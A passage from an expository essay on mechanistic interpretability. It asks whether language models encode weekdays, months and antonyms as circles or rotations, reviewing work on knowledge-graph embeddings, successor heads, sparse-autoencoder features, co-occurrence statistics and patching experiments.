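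A fitted matrix can predict a held-out step only from the part of the new starting vector that lies in the span of the old ones. If the seven weekday vectors are at right angles to each other, the smallest-norm matrix that fits six of the steps maps the seventh day's vector to zero.

Restricting the matrix also makes the test harder to pass. A matrix that preserves lengths and angles can take each day to the next only if all seven vectors are equally long and the angle between any two days depends only on how many days apart they are. Gupta and colleagues measured uneven gaps, which rule out an exact rotation of their circle but still allow an approximate rotation or an exact linear map of a stretched circle.

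An experimenter can also project the days onto a plane before fitting the matrix. A 2×2 matrix has only four entries, so two steps from one day to the next determine it and the other five can test it, provided the experimenter didn't use them to choose the plane.

### Rotations in knowledge graphs

Designers of knowledge-graph methods used rotations to solve this problem before anyone looked for them in language models. TransE, which adds a vector for each relation, can't represent marriage without pushing the vectors of spouses together. In RotatE, Sun and colleagues replaced addition with multiplication. Each entity is a list of complex numbers, which one can picture as points in separate planes. Each relation is a list of complex numbers of length 1, and multiplying by such a number rotates a point around zero:

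tᵢ = hᵢrᵢ, with |rᵢ| = 1

Here h is the first entity, r is the relation, and t is the second entity. For a symmetric relation such as marriage, every rᵢ is 1 or −1. Two spouses can then be far apart in the planes where rᵢ is −1. The same method gives a vector for "the day after" if each rᵢ is a rotation by a multiple of 360/7 degrees.

Sun and colleagues examined which of six methods can represent four patterns: symmetric relations, relations that never hold in both directions, inverse relations, and relations composed of two others. Only RotatE could represent all four. TransE could represent all but symmetric relations. ComplEx, an earlier method that also uses complex numbers, could represent symmetry but not composition, which would be enough for antonyms but not for weekdays. In RotatE, composing two relations adds their angles, so seven steps of 360/7 degrees make a full turn.

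RotatE learns vectors that suit rotations because it trains the entities and relations together for that purpose. A language model learns to predict text, which does not require it to arrange its activations the same way. The RotatE experiments also mainly test whether it can predict one missing fact at a time, not whether a chain of predictions returns to its start.

### Rotating "king" to get "queen"

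Word vectors are a fairer test, because they are trained without matrices for relations. *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared three ways of solving the analogies of Mikolov and colleagues: adding an offset, multiplying by an unrestricted matrix, and multiplying by an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate and reflect. Average accuracy was 78.2% with offsets, 79.8% with unrestricted matrices and 76.1% with orthogonal ones.

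In the "opposite" category, the orthogonal matrix did best, with 62.1% compared with 51.7% for the offset. This is weak evidence for antonyms, because the percentages correspond to 18 and 15 correct answers out of 29, a difference of three words, and the category's pairs run in only one direction.

To fit each matrix, Ethayarajh averaged the offsets of the word pairs to get a vector b, added b to the vectors of 2,000 random words, and looked for the matrix that best reproduced those additions. Fitting the matrix directly to the pairs would have led to overfitting, because there are far fewer pairs than dimensions. The method avoids this problem, but the resulting matrix approximates adding an offset.

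For the unrestricted matrix, one can work out what this implies for repeated steps. The least-squares formula simplifies to

Ax = x + (w · x)b

where w is the vector for which w · x comes closest to 1 across the random words. A second application gives

A²x = x + (w · x)(2 + w · b)b

This returns to x if w · b is −2. But if w · x is close to 1 for both words of a typical pair, then w · b is close to 0, and the second step moves the vector about as far as the first. Fitting the matrix this way therefore makes it behave like an offset.

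The method also can't learn a two-way relation, because the average offset b is then zero and the matrix that best approximates adding zero is the identity. Ethayarajh's results therefore show that matrices can replace offsets for one-way relations, but not that word vectors contain rotations that complete a cycle. The experiments applied each matrix only once.

### Reflecting words in a mirror

Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, looked for a map that undoes itself when applied twice. They wanted to change attributes such as a word's gender without first specifying whether the word is male or female. A reflection, unlike an offset, doesn't require that information, because the same operation turns male words into female ones and female words into male ones.

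They trained a small neural network to find a mirror for each of four relations. The antonym data had 1,354 pairs for training and another 290 for testing, in word vectors with 300 dimensions. With so many more words than dimensions, a good score would have meant something. An answer counted as correct only if the partner was the nearest word to the result, and the program could also return the original word. For GloVe vectors, they report these scores:

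| Method | Male and female | Singular and plural | Capital and country | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One offset, always added | 25.0% | 2.0% | 26.0% | – |
| One offset, added or subtracted as needed | 50.0% | 4.0% | 44.0% | – |
| One mirror for the relation | 12.5% | 2.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| A separate mirror for each word | 45.8% | 50.0% | 76.0% | 33.5% |
| Neural network without a mirror | 4.2% | 10.0% | 18.0% | 36.7% |

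The test evidently covers both directions, since there were 12 male–female test pairs and 12.5% is 3 out of 24 words. As one would expect, always adding the offset gets about half as many words right as using the correct sign for each direction.

A single mirror failed completely on antonyms, with both GloVe and word2vec vectors. This fits the temperature and size example, in which one mirror can't swap pairs that differ in different qualities. But the strict scoring may explain part of the failure. Plurals have fairly regular offsets, yet a single mirror got only 2% of them right, and even an offset with the correct sign got only 4%.

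Giving each word its own mirror raised the antonym score to 33.5%, but the map is no longer linear because a neural network chooses the mirror from the word's vector. Ishibashi and colleagues point out that the map also no longer guarantees a return to the start. The mirror for "hot" may send it to "cold", but "cold" may have a different mirror that doesn't send it back. They found that the two words of a pair tend to get similar mirrors, which should help the second reflection return to the first word, but their accuracy scores measure only single reflections.

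The network without a mirror did slightly better on antonyms, but it left unchanged only about 1% of the words that should have stayed the same, compared with 100% for the mirrors. None of the methods compared was a single matrix that flips several directions, so the results don't show whether such a matrix could handle antonyms.

### Successor heads

Experimenters don't always need to fit a matrix, because a language model already contains its own. Each attention head has a fixed matrix, called its OV matrix. In the successor heads that Gould and colleagues describe, this matrix maps a word to the next item in a sequence.

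To find them, Gould and colleagues passed each word through the model's first MLP, multiplied the result by a head's OV matrix and converted the product into scores for the next token. A head succeeded on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scored higher than every other weekday, including "Monday". They called a head a successor head if it succeeded on more than half of the words in eight lists, which included the full and abbreviated names of days and months.

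Sunday to Monday and December to January counted as correct steps. But only four of the 294 words in the lists, not counting variants such as different capitalisation, require a wrap-around step, so a head could fail on all four and still easily qualify.

Successor heads may also have trouble at the end of a cycle, where the next item is the first one in the sequence. The strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, gives higher scores to later items in a sequence than to earlier ones. With "fifth" as its input, for example, it scores words such as "ninth" above words such as "second".

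Gould and colleagues then looked at what the matrix acts on and found ten directions that encode a number's last digit, so "2", "32" and "February" share a direction. Replacing the direction for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth" made the head's top answer "eighth" instead of "sixth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such replacements worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, but they didn't work for weekdays.

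A period of ten doesn't suit a cycle of seven or twelve. Gould and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the numbers up to 500 to read off remainders after division by seven and by twelve. When tested on weekdays, the classifier for seven got none of the seven days right. The classifier for twelve identified 8 of the 12 months, fewer than the 10 that the classifier for last digits got right. Weekdays may still have a seven-step structure of their own, because the classifier for seven learned only from numbers, where remainders after division by seven were among the hardest to read.

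Successor heads are still good evidence that models use a matrix to take single steps. When Gould and colleagues removed each head's direct contribution in turn from Pythia-1.4B, the successor head mattered most in all 64 numbered lists they tested. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports another such head, which gave the next item for 90.6% of number words, compared with 3.0% for the average head. Both results concern numbers, so they show less about how models use the matrix for days.

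Gould and colleagues didn't test repeated steps. The OV matrix can't be applied repeatedly on its own because its input and output are different kinds of vector. The researchers did train a map from the input kind to the output kind, and it preserved the identity of 97.4% of 1,000 words that weren't in its training data. With a similar map T in the other direction, one could apply the matrix T × OV to Monday seven times and check whether the result is Monday.

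### Antonym heads

Some attention heads do the same for opposites. In Pythia-1b, a smaller model from the same family, the OV matrix of one head in layer 9 gives the highest score to the right antonym for a little over 60% of 108 words. The words form 54 pairs, and each word is used as an input, so the same matrix has to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". At 60% accuracy, it must work in both directions for at least a fifth of the pairs. Some of its mistakes are reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud" where the list has "quiet".

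The matrix also has roughly the form needed to swap antonyms, which requires multiplying some directions by −1. Its largest eigenvalues, the numbers by which it rescales certain directions, are negative, nearly real and close to 1 in size. But this head, too, turns one kind of vector into another, so an eigenvalue near −1 doesn't show that it reverses a word's meaning. Attempts to isolate the reversed directions and change them have been inconclusive.

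Heads like this appear in 11 of 13 models with up to 3 billion parameters, judging by plots of their scores. The two exceptions are very small models whose best heads raise the scores of all related words, so "north" raises "east" and "west" as well as "south". Evidence on whether the heads matter for predicting antonyms comes from four models. In two of them, replacing the strongest antonym head's output with its average hurt these predictions more than doing the same to any other head. In the other two, replacing some other head's output hurt them more. No one has tested applying one of these matrices twice.

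### Affine maps from the model's own responses

The affine maps of Hernandez and colleagues cover more of the model than a single head does. They approximate the whole computation from a word's activation in a middle layer to the model's answer. For adjectives and their antonyms, the map gave the same answer as GPT-J for 69% of words that weren't among its eight examples. The figure was 98% for comparatives, 95% for the past tense, and 6% for companies and their chief executives.

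Eight examples are enough to estimate W, a matrix with millions of entries, because Hernandez and colleagues measure the model's response to small changes, which gives a whole matrix for each example. When they instead fit W to the eight pairs with ordinary regression, the results were worse, as we would expect from the warning about independent vectors.

They also tested whether the map describes something the model uses. Suppose that the model gives the answer o for one word and o′ for another. If the map is right, the change

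Δx = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

should turn the first word's activation into one for which the model answers o′. (They used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W.) This worked for 86% of antonyms. It is good evidence that W finds directions on which the model's answer depends, though the model may still respond to them non-linearly.

The antonym map can't be applied to its own output, because it takes a word's activation after layer 8 and produces the last layer's vector for the answer. Applying it again would require decoding that vector into a word, such as "cold", and then getting that word's activation after layer 8. Hernandez and colleagues didn't test this, and their 47 relations don't include weekdays or months.

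Later work on such maps keeps the same one-way design. Christ and colleagues also map the subject's vector to a prediction of the answer, and score the map by how often its top answer is correct. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* points out that an affine approximation only requires the model's response to be smooth, since any smooth function is approximately affine close to a given point. A high score for single steps would not show that W leads back to the start. Testing that would first require a version of W whose output can serve as its input.

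## Why do weekdays and months lie on a circle?

Months probably lie on a circle because of how often their names appear together in text. January appears near February and December more often than near August. When a model compresses such regularities into vectors, the twelve months form a closed loop. The same explanation is plausible for weekdays, but the experiments supporting it used months and dates.

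### How the circles came to light

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with a general search for concepts that need more than one direction. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a few vectors out of a large dictionary:

x ≈ D · ReLU(E x)

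The columns of D are the dictionary vectors. Multiplying x by the matrix E gives one number for each of them, and ReLU turns the negative numbers into 0. Training penalises both the error and the number of vectors in use. Researchers often interpret each dictionary vector as one concept, such as the Eiffel Tower.

A circle doesn't suit such a dictionary. A few vectors would be enough to describe every point on it, but several of them would have to be active at once, which the penalty discourages. The autoencoder should instead learn many vectors that point to different places on the circle, each at a small angle to the next. Engels and colleagues therefore searched in three steps:

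1. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions.
2. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, leaving out all other dictionary vectors.
3. They projected the results onto pairs of principal components, which are the directions along which the points vary most, and looked for structure by eye and with automatic scores.

In layer 7 of GPT-2, one group of features placed the seven days around a circle in calendar order, and two other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles of days and months in layer 8. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first measured how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

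With only seven weekdays, choosing the clearest view could produce calendar order by chance. Only about 1 in 20 million random arrangements of the twelve months around a circle follows the calendar, so chance is not a plausible explanation for their order.

### A plane instead of a direction

A concept plotted on two axes may not need two dimensions, because the plot might combine two simpler concepts. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or some of the points may lie in a lower-dimensional space of their own, as they would if every breed of dog had its own direction. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

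Points spread around a circle pass both tests. A point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. No straight line contains more than two of the points.

Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information, over all rotations, that one coordinate gives about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. When 1,000 groups of dictionary vectors in GPT-2 were ranked on a combination of the two scores, the days of the week came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

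These scores don't show whether the points form a circle or follow calendar order, since seven irregularly scattered points would have dependent coordinates too. Engels and colleagues also note that their definitions are purely statistical and don't involve changing the model. They say they can't explain why they found so few other features with a clear meaning.

Their result affects only part of the linear representation hypothesis. They still describe an activation as a sum of the concepts present, but each term may now fill a plane or a larger space:

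h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₙfₙ

Here fᵢ is a short vector, such as the two coordinates of a day on its circle, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into the activation space, which has thousands of dimensions. Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, but they reject the claim that every concept is a single direction.

One could still defend that claim by counting each day as a separate concept with its own direction, but one would then have to explain why the seven directions point around a circle.

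### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from word counts. They assume that how often two months appear near each other depends only on the interval between them, apart from how common each month is:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · c(interval between i and j)

P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of the two words separately. If the factor c is 3 for two months, they appear close together three times as often as they would if writers placed them independently.

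Word vectors of the 2013 kind learn from exactly such counts. To a good approximation, training makes the dot product of two word vectors match the logarithm of this factor:

w(i) · w(j) ≈ M(i, j) ≈ log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

So M(i, j) also depends only on the interval. In a table of M for all twelve months, each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This kind of table is called a circulant matrix.

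Four seasons are enough to show how this produces a circle. Suppose that the table has these invented values:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The word vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, the lists of numbers that the table only rescales. One of them, (1, 1, 1, 1), is the same for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The table multiplies both (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) by 3. Used as coordinates, these two lists put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), which are four points on a circle in the right order. The table multiplies the remaining eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), by only 1, so it raises winter and summer just slightly above the plane of the circle and lowers spring and autumn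 slightly below it.

For any number of words, the eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave replaces each value of the wave with a weighted sum of all its values, and the weight m(r) depends only on the distance r:

Σ m(r) cos(θ(t + r)) = [ Σ m(r) cos(θr) ] · cos(θt)

The sum runs over all intervals r, forwards and backwards. The sine terms cancel because the weights are the same in both directions. This leaves the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on t, so the wave is an eigenvector. The wave must also complete a whole number of cycles in a year, which restricts θ to multiples of 30 degrees per month.

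If t counts the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, the vector of month t, measured from the average of all twelve, is

w(t) = √(2/12) · ( a₁ cos 30°t, a₁ sin 30°t, a₂ cos 60°t, a₂ sin 60°t, … )

The factor √(2/12) adjusts for the number of words. Each aₖ is the square root of an eigenvalue and sets the size of one pair of coordinates. The pair with a₁ goes around once a year and forms the circle. The pair with a₂ goes around twice a year, and so on up to five times. The last coordinate is unpaired, has the factor √(1/12), and switches sign each month. Seven weekdays would have three pairs, which turn by the same three angles as the planes of a seven-step matrix.

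The circle stands out because a₁ is the largest. In Wikipedia, M falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. If each extra month multiplies it by q, the formula of Karkada and colleagues gives, apart from an overall scale,

aₖ² ∝ (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(30°k) + q²)

As k rises from 1 to 6, the cosine falls, so the denominator grows and aₖ shrinks. With q = 0.5, for example, a₁² is nearly twice a₂², and the circle accounts for 43% of the total variance. The remaining variance bends the loop through other dimensions, and a plot of the two main components doesn't show this bending.

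### Months in Wikipedia and Gemma 2 2B

Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting two words as close if they were at most 16 words apart. The table for the months was almost circulant and fit the exponential curve well, except in the entries that pair a month with itself. That exception adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it doesn't change their order.

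Word vectors computed from these counts placed the months on a circle. "May" was out of place because it is also a common verb, and it was not used to choose the axes. In another test, phrases such as "January 1" were treated as single words, and all 365 dates formed a loop with the predicted higher frequencies.

The experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, used the last token's activation from the sentence "The month of the year is January" and from the same sentence with each of the other eleven months. The months again formed a circle, and the dot products between their activations followed the predicted pattern. When the prompt contained only the month's name, "May" remained displaced in every layer. With the full sentence, the displacement faded through the layers, which means that context can correct distortions caused by the word counts.

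The theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the components, but usually not their overall scale. Its simplest version requires a table with no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption gives the same geometry. Their proofs cover only word vectors, so the evidence for Gemma is that its activations have the predicted shape.

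They also didn't test weekdays. If the co-occurrence of two days depended only on the interval between them, neighbouring days would all be equally far apart on the circle. Gupta and colleagues measured uneven gaps in Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests this assumption holds only roughly. Writers may well treat the weekend differently from the other five days.

### Why the circles bend

The circles in Engels and colleagues' figures look flat because the figures have only two axes. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the same kind of data from Mistral 7B in three dimensions. The loops of days and months bend up and down in the third dimension.

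Karkada and colleagues find the same saddle shape in their month vectors and attribute it to the coordinates that complete two cycles per year. Modell and colleagues suggest that the shape may be useful, because a curve that bends through more dimensions lets the next layer compute more functions of a concept with a linear formula, such as its square as well as its value. The two explanations could both be true, but only Karkada and colleagues' statistical explanation predicts which way the loop should bend.

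A linear map can still take each month to the next despite the bends, because a matrix can rotate each pair of coordinates by its own angle.

Modell and colleagues describe a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days from one to another. They prove that lengths along such a loop are proportional to distances in the concept if, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two representations is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance between the values.

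For the dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, the two kinds of distance had a correlation of 0.97 after projection onto a few principal components. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, the difference in years fitted badly because later years lay further apart. A logarithmic scale, counted back from the model's release in 2019, gave a correlation of 0.99. A model may therefore space equal intervals unequally, so the assumption of Karkada and colleagues has to be checked for each concept.

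### Erasing the months' shared counts

If the circle came only from months appearing near other months, it should disappear without those counts. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the table of counts. For every pair of months, they set P(i, j) to P(i)P(j), the value it would have if the two months occurred independently, which makes M(i, j) zero. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they deleted no text. Deleting those sentences would have changed more, because it would also have removed other words that appeared near the months.

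They then computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, with "May" again excluded when choosing the axes. The dot products between months were even close to the values that the edit had erased.

The information had survived in other words. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Two neighbouring months therefore share many seasonal companions even if they never appear together. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year that a passage is about:

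P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here tᵢ is the season in which word i is most common. The function g is largest when t equals tᵢ, falls as t moves away, and averages zero over the year. If the season is the only thing that connects two words, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K measures how much the seasons of the two words overlap. The interval rule now holds for all seasonal words, with no need to assume it separately for the months.

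The circle is robust because many words contribute to it. The seasonal eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit affects only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. With enough seasonal words, the edit hardly changes the main eigenvectors. For the circle to survive, the vectors must also have far fewer dimensions than there are words. In the simplest version of the theory, vectors with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the edited table exactly, including its zeros, and the circle would be lost.

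A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Karkada and colleagues built vectors from only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, with the counts between months still erased, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. They had chosen the seasonal words by how closely they followed the months through the calendar, and randomly chosen words gave larger errors, so the experiment shows only that a few suitable words are enough.

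Seasonal words also address a question that Dai's argument left open. No context word can become more common by the same factor at every step around a cycle, but "ski" can become more common towards winter and less common towards summer, so the changes cancel over the year.

### Circles from statistics and circles from calculation

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) obtained a circle of months from word statistics in another kind of network, an autoencoder. They listed which of 10,000 common words occurred in each Wikipedia passage, ignoring word order, and trained the autoencoder to compress each passage's list into 1,000 numbers and rebuild it.

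With ten times as many words as dimensions, the words' directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap can help when words tend to occur together, whereas the usual picture treats it as noise that a network should keep small and filter out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced the simple networks behind the usual picture, noted that correlated features sometimes merge but had no general theory of such cases. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, "December" made the network more likely to restore "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

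On this account, the circle consists of twelve overlapping directions, each indicating whether one month is present. A linear formula could recover the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). This is close to the defence of the one-direction claim, in which each month is a separate concept and the statistics explain why the directions form a circle.

Prieto and colleagues contrast such "presence-coding" with "value-coding", in which a network stores a quantity it needs for a calculation. Their example is a network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data, so there were no co-occurrences to learn from, yet the network learned the numbers' sines and cosines, which placed them on circles. Its accuracy was 94% when only the directions encoding these values were kept, and 3% when they were removed.

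They propose to distinguish the two cases by checking whether a structure matches the co-occurrences in the data. This test can't distinguish them for months in a language model, because the circle would match the co-occurrences even if the model also used it to calculate.

A presence-coding circle also depends on how many dimensions the network has. When Prieto and colleagues enlarged their autoencoder, the directions for the months moved towards right angles with one another and the circle faded, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept an ordered structure. Twelve artificial features formed a circle in fewer than six dimensions and opposite pairs between six and ten. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction.

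Word vectors have to match co-occurrence counts, so extra dimensions don't remove the circle unless someone has edited the counts. An autoencoder, by contrast, only has to reproduce its input, which is easiest with separate directions. A language model is trained for neither task, so its circles could depend on its size in some other way.

### A rotation that nobody need apply

Word statistics can make a rotation possible, because the interval rule spaces the months regularly, as a rotation requires. But the word vectors of Karkada and colleagues are only a table of numbers, and they contain the circle even though no part of the method adds months or looks up the next one.

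The same gap appears in a language model, GPT-2. It has circles of days and months, but when Engels and colleagues gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 right for days and 10 of 144 for months. Random guessing would average 7 and 12. To find out whether larger models use their circles, they changed those models' activations.

The counts also leave out the direction of time. P(i, j) is the same as P(j, i), so reversing the calendar would leave the table for the months unchanged. A 30-degree turn in either direction fits the circle equally well, so the geometry doesn't determine which one leads to the next month. A model has to learn that from something else, such as the order in which months appear in lists.

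### Antonyms

The theory explains almost nothing about antonyms. For a cycle of two words, the table has one value on the diagonal and another off it, so its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Removing the average reduces the circle to a line with "hot" at one end and "cold" at the other, but the same is true of any two words whose vectors have equal length. The hard question about antonyms is whether different pairs can share one map, which a theory of a single cycle doesn't address.

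The theory is most closely related to the model in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, where each word has a value of +1 or −1 for each of several attributes, such as male or female. Under its assumptions, changing one attribute from −1 to +1 shifts every word by the same vector, which explains analogies such as king–queen. Karkada and colleagues combine this model with the seasonal one and show that circles and constant offsets can coexist in dimensions at right angles to each other.

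In the attribute model, every word has a value for every attribute, so "hot" would have a size as well as a temperature. If a matrix reversed both the temperature and size directions to handle "big" and "small" too, it would change both values in "hot" and would not produce "cold".

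## Does the model use the circle to count days and months?

Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most detailed evidence, probably doesn't use the circle to count days and months. Its activations for the months lie on a circle, but it seems to answer "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Earlier experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B found that moving a day to another place on the circle changes the answer. This shows that those models can read the day from the circle, but not that they count by going around it.

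### Adding angles

Researchers had good reason to expect language models to count on the circle, because small transformers do. Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined one that had learned modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so a sum that passes the end of the cycle wraps around to the beginning without any extra step.

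For weekdays, P is 7. On the evenly spaced circle with Monday at 0 degrees, Wednesday is at 102.9 degrees, and adding five days moves 257.1 degrees further around. The total is 360 degrees, which is the same point as 0 degrees, so five days after Wednesday is Monday.

A network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it needs the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

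sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With x for Wednesday and y for five days, these give (0.05 + 0.95, −0.22 + 0.22) = (1, 0), which are Monday's coordinates.

If the interval is always five days, cos y and sin y are constants, and the formulas multiply by a fixed rotation matrix. But if the interval comes from the prompt, the network has to multiply two quantities that both vary, which no single matrix can do. "Five days after" can therefore be a linear map even though adding any number of days can't.

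The network also has to turn the resulting point into an answer. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a pattern common to many studies of modular addition, in which the possible answers have output vectors on a circle too. If a and b are the two inputs, the score of answer k is then proportional to

cos(360° · (a + b − k) / P)

This is highest when k equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of P.

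Researchers call this method the "clock" algorithm. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found another, the "pizza" algorithm, in some transformers, as Kantamneni and Tegmark note in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). Both descriptions come from networks trained only on modular addition. A language model also has to learn ordinary addition, where 6 + 8 is 14, not 2 as it is modulo 12.

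### Changing the day in the question

Engels and colleagues gave two larger models the kind of question that GPT-2 had failed, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". The intervals ran up to seven days or twelve months. As the model's answer, they took whichever day or month had the highest score, ignoring all other words. The last two columns below count only the questions about a full cycle, where the right answer is the starting day or month:

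| Model | All weekday questions | All month questions | Seven days from … | Twelve months from … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 | 4 of 7 | 12 of 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 | 0 of 7 | 11 of 12 |

Mistral never answered with the starting day when asked to add seven days. Of its 37 mistakes in the two tasks, 30 were exactly one day or one month too early, as if it sometimes counted the starting day as the first. Llama 3 8B made a different kind of mistake with weekdays, answering "Tuesday" in 11 of its 20 wrong answers. Both models did very badly when Engels and colleagues wrote the problems as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

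To test whether the circle affects the answer, they changed the activation of the day's token:

1. They reduced the activations to their five main principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the seven points of a regular circle.
2. They chose a different day and moved the activation to that day's point on the circle.
3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could affect the answer.

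If the prompt asks for two days from Monday, moving the point on the circle from Monday to Thursday should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. Engels and colleagues tried every such replacement, 294 for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, moving the point worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month.

The circle found earlier with a sparse autoencoder, without using arithmetic prompts, worked nearly as well as the fitted one. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.01 with the autoencoder's circle and 2.58 with the fitted circle. A lead of 2.58 makes the new answer about 13 times as likely as the old one. At layer 6, the autoencoder's circle still gave a lead of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. The fitting procedure therefore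 did not create the model's use of the circle.

The experiment supports the claim on Engels and colleagues' conference poster, "Yes, the circle is causal!", but only for the day named in the question. It doesn't show how the model counts from that day, because it only swaps one day for another. Any way of adding two days to Thursday gives Saturday, so a model that looked up the answer in a table would pass the same test.

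Engels and colleagues also looked for a circle of answers at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The main principal components didn't show one. They then subtracted everything a regression could predict from the starting day alone or the interval alone. At layer 25 of Mistral, the remainder formed a very clear circle, ordered by the answer. They suggested that the late MLPs might use the clock or pizza algorithm. However, a model could arrange its answers in a circle after finding them by some other method.

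### Questions that pass the end of the year

In their 2026 study of months, weekdays and hours, Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B counts by rotating around the circle. The model has trouble with questions that wrap past the end of the cycle, which they take as a first clue that it does not. They argue that a model rotating around a circle should do no worse on "four months after November" than on "four months after January".

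The gap between questions that wrap around and those that don't is larger for months than for weekdays. For months, with intervals of up to one cycle, the reported figures imply that the model got all 66 questions right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 52 of the 78 that wrapped around (67%). For weekdays, it got 20 of 21 right without wrapping and 25 of 28 with it, a difference too small to mean much. With intervals of up to two cycles, accuracy fell further, to about 50% for weekdays and months in the second cycle.

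These errors alone are weak evidence against a rotation. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, missed only one of 144 month questions in the earlier study, which used different wording and allowed only months as answers. Determining which method the model uses requires examining its internal computations.

### Where the model combines the month and the interval

To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used patching, which replaces part of an activation in one run with the same part from another run. They looked for a small set of directions that carries a single piece of information, such as the starting month. Let R be a matrix whose columns are those directions, h the activation in the original prompt and h′ the activation in the other prompt. The patched activation is

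h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

Everything outside the chosen directions stays the same. Suppose the model must find the month two months after April in the original prompt, and six months after October in the other. If R encodes only the starting month, the patched model should answer "December", two months after October. Training adjusts R so that such replacements produce the expected answer as often as possible.

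At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, the experimenters could replace the starting weekday in 99% of test pairs by changing only eight directions, and the interval equally often by changing another eight. For months, the figures were 93% and 97%. Just after that MLP, replacing the starting month worked far less often, but they could now replace the answer itself. The MLP therefore seems to combine the starting point and the interval.

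The test pairs were new but came from the same small set of prompts as the training pairs, so the high scores don't show that the directions would work for other wordings. However, the separate searches for weekdays, months, hours and ordinary addition all pointed to layer 18, which would be surprising if each result depended only on quirks of its own prompts.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the circle, using the method of Engels and colleagues. In many layers, they found it at the token naming the day or month. At the last token, no reliable circle of answers appeared until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer could first be replaced.

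I don't think this absence settles much by itself. The search covered only the top five principal components, and Engels and colleagues had to subtract the effects of the day and interval before they could see their circle of answers. The search could have missed a circle at layer 18 for the same reason.

### Six months after August is fourteen

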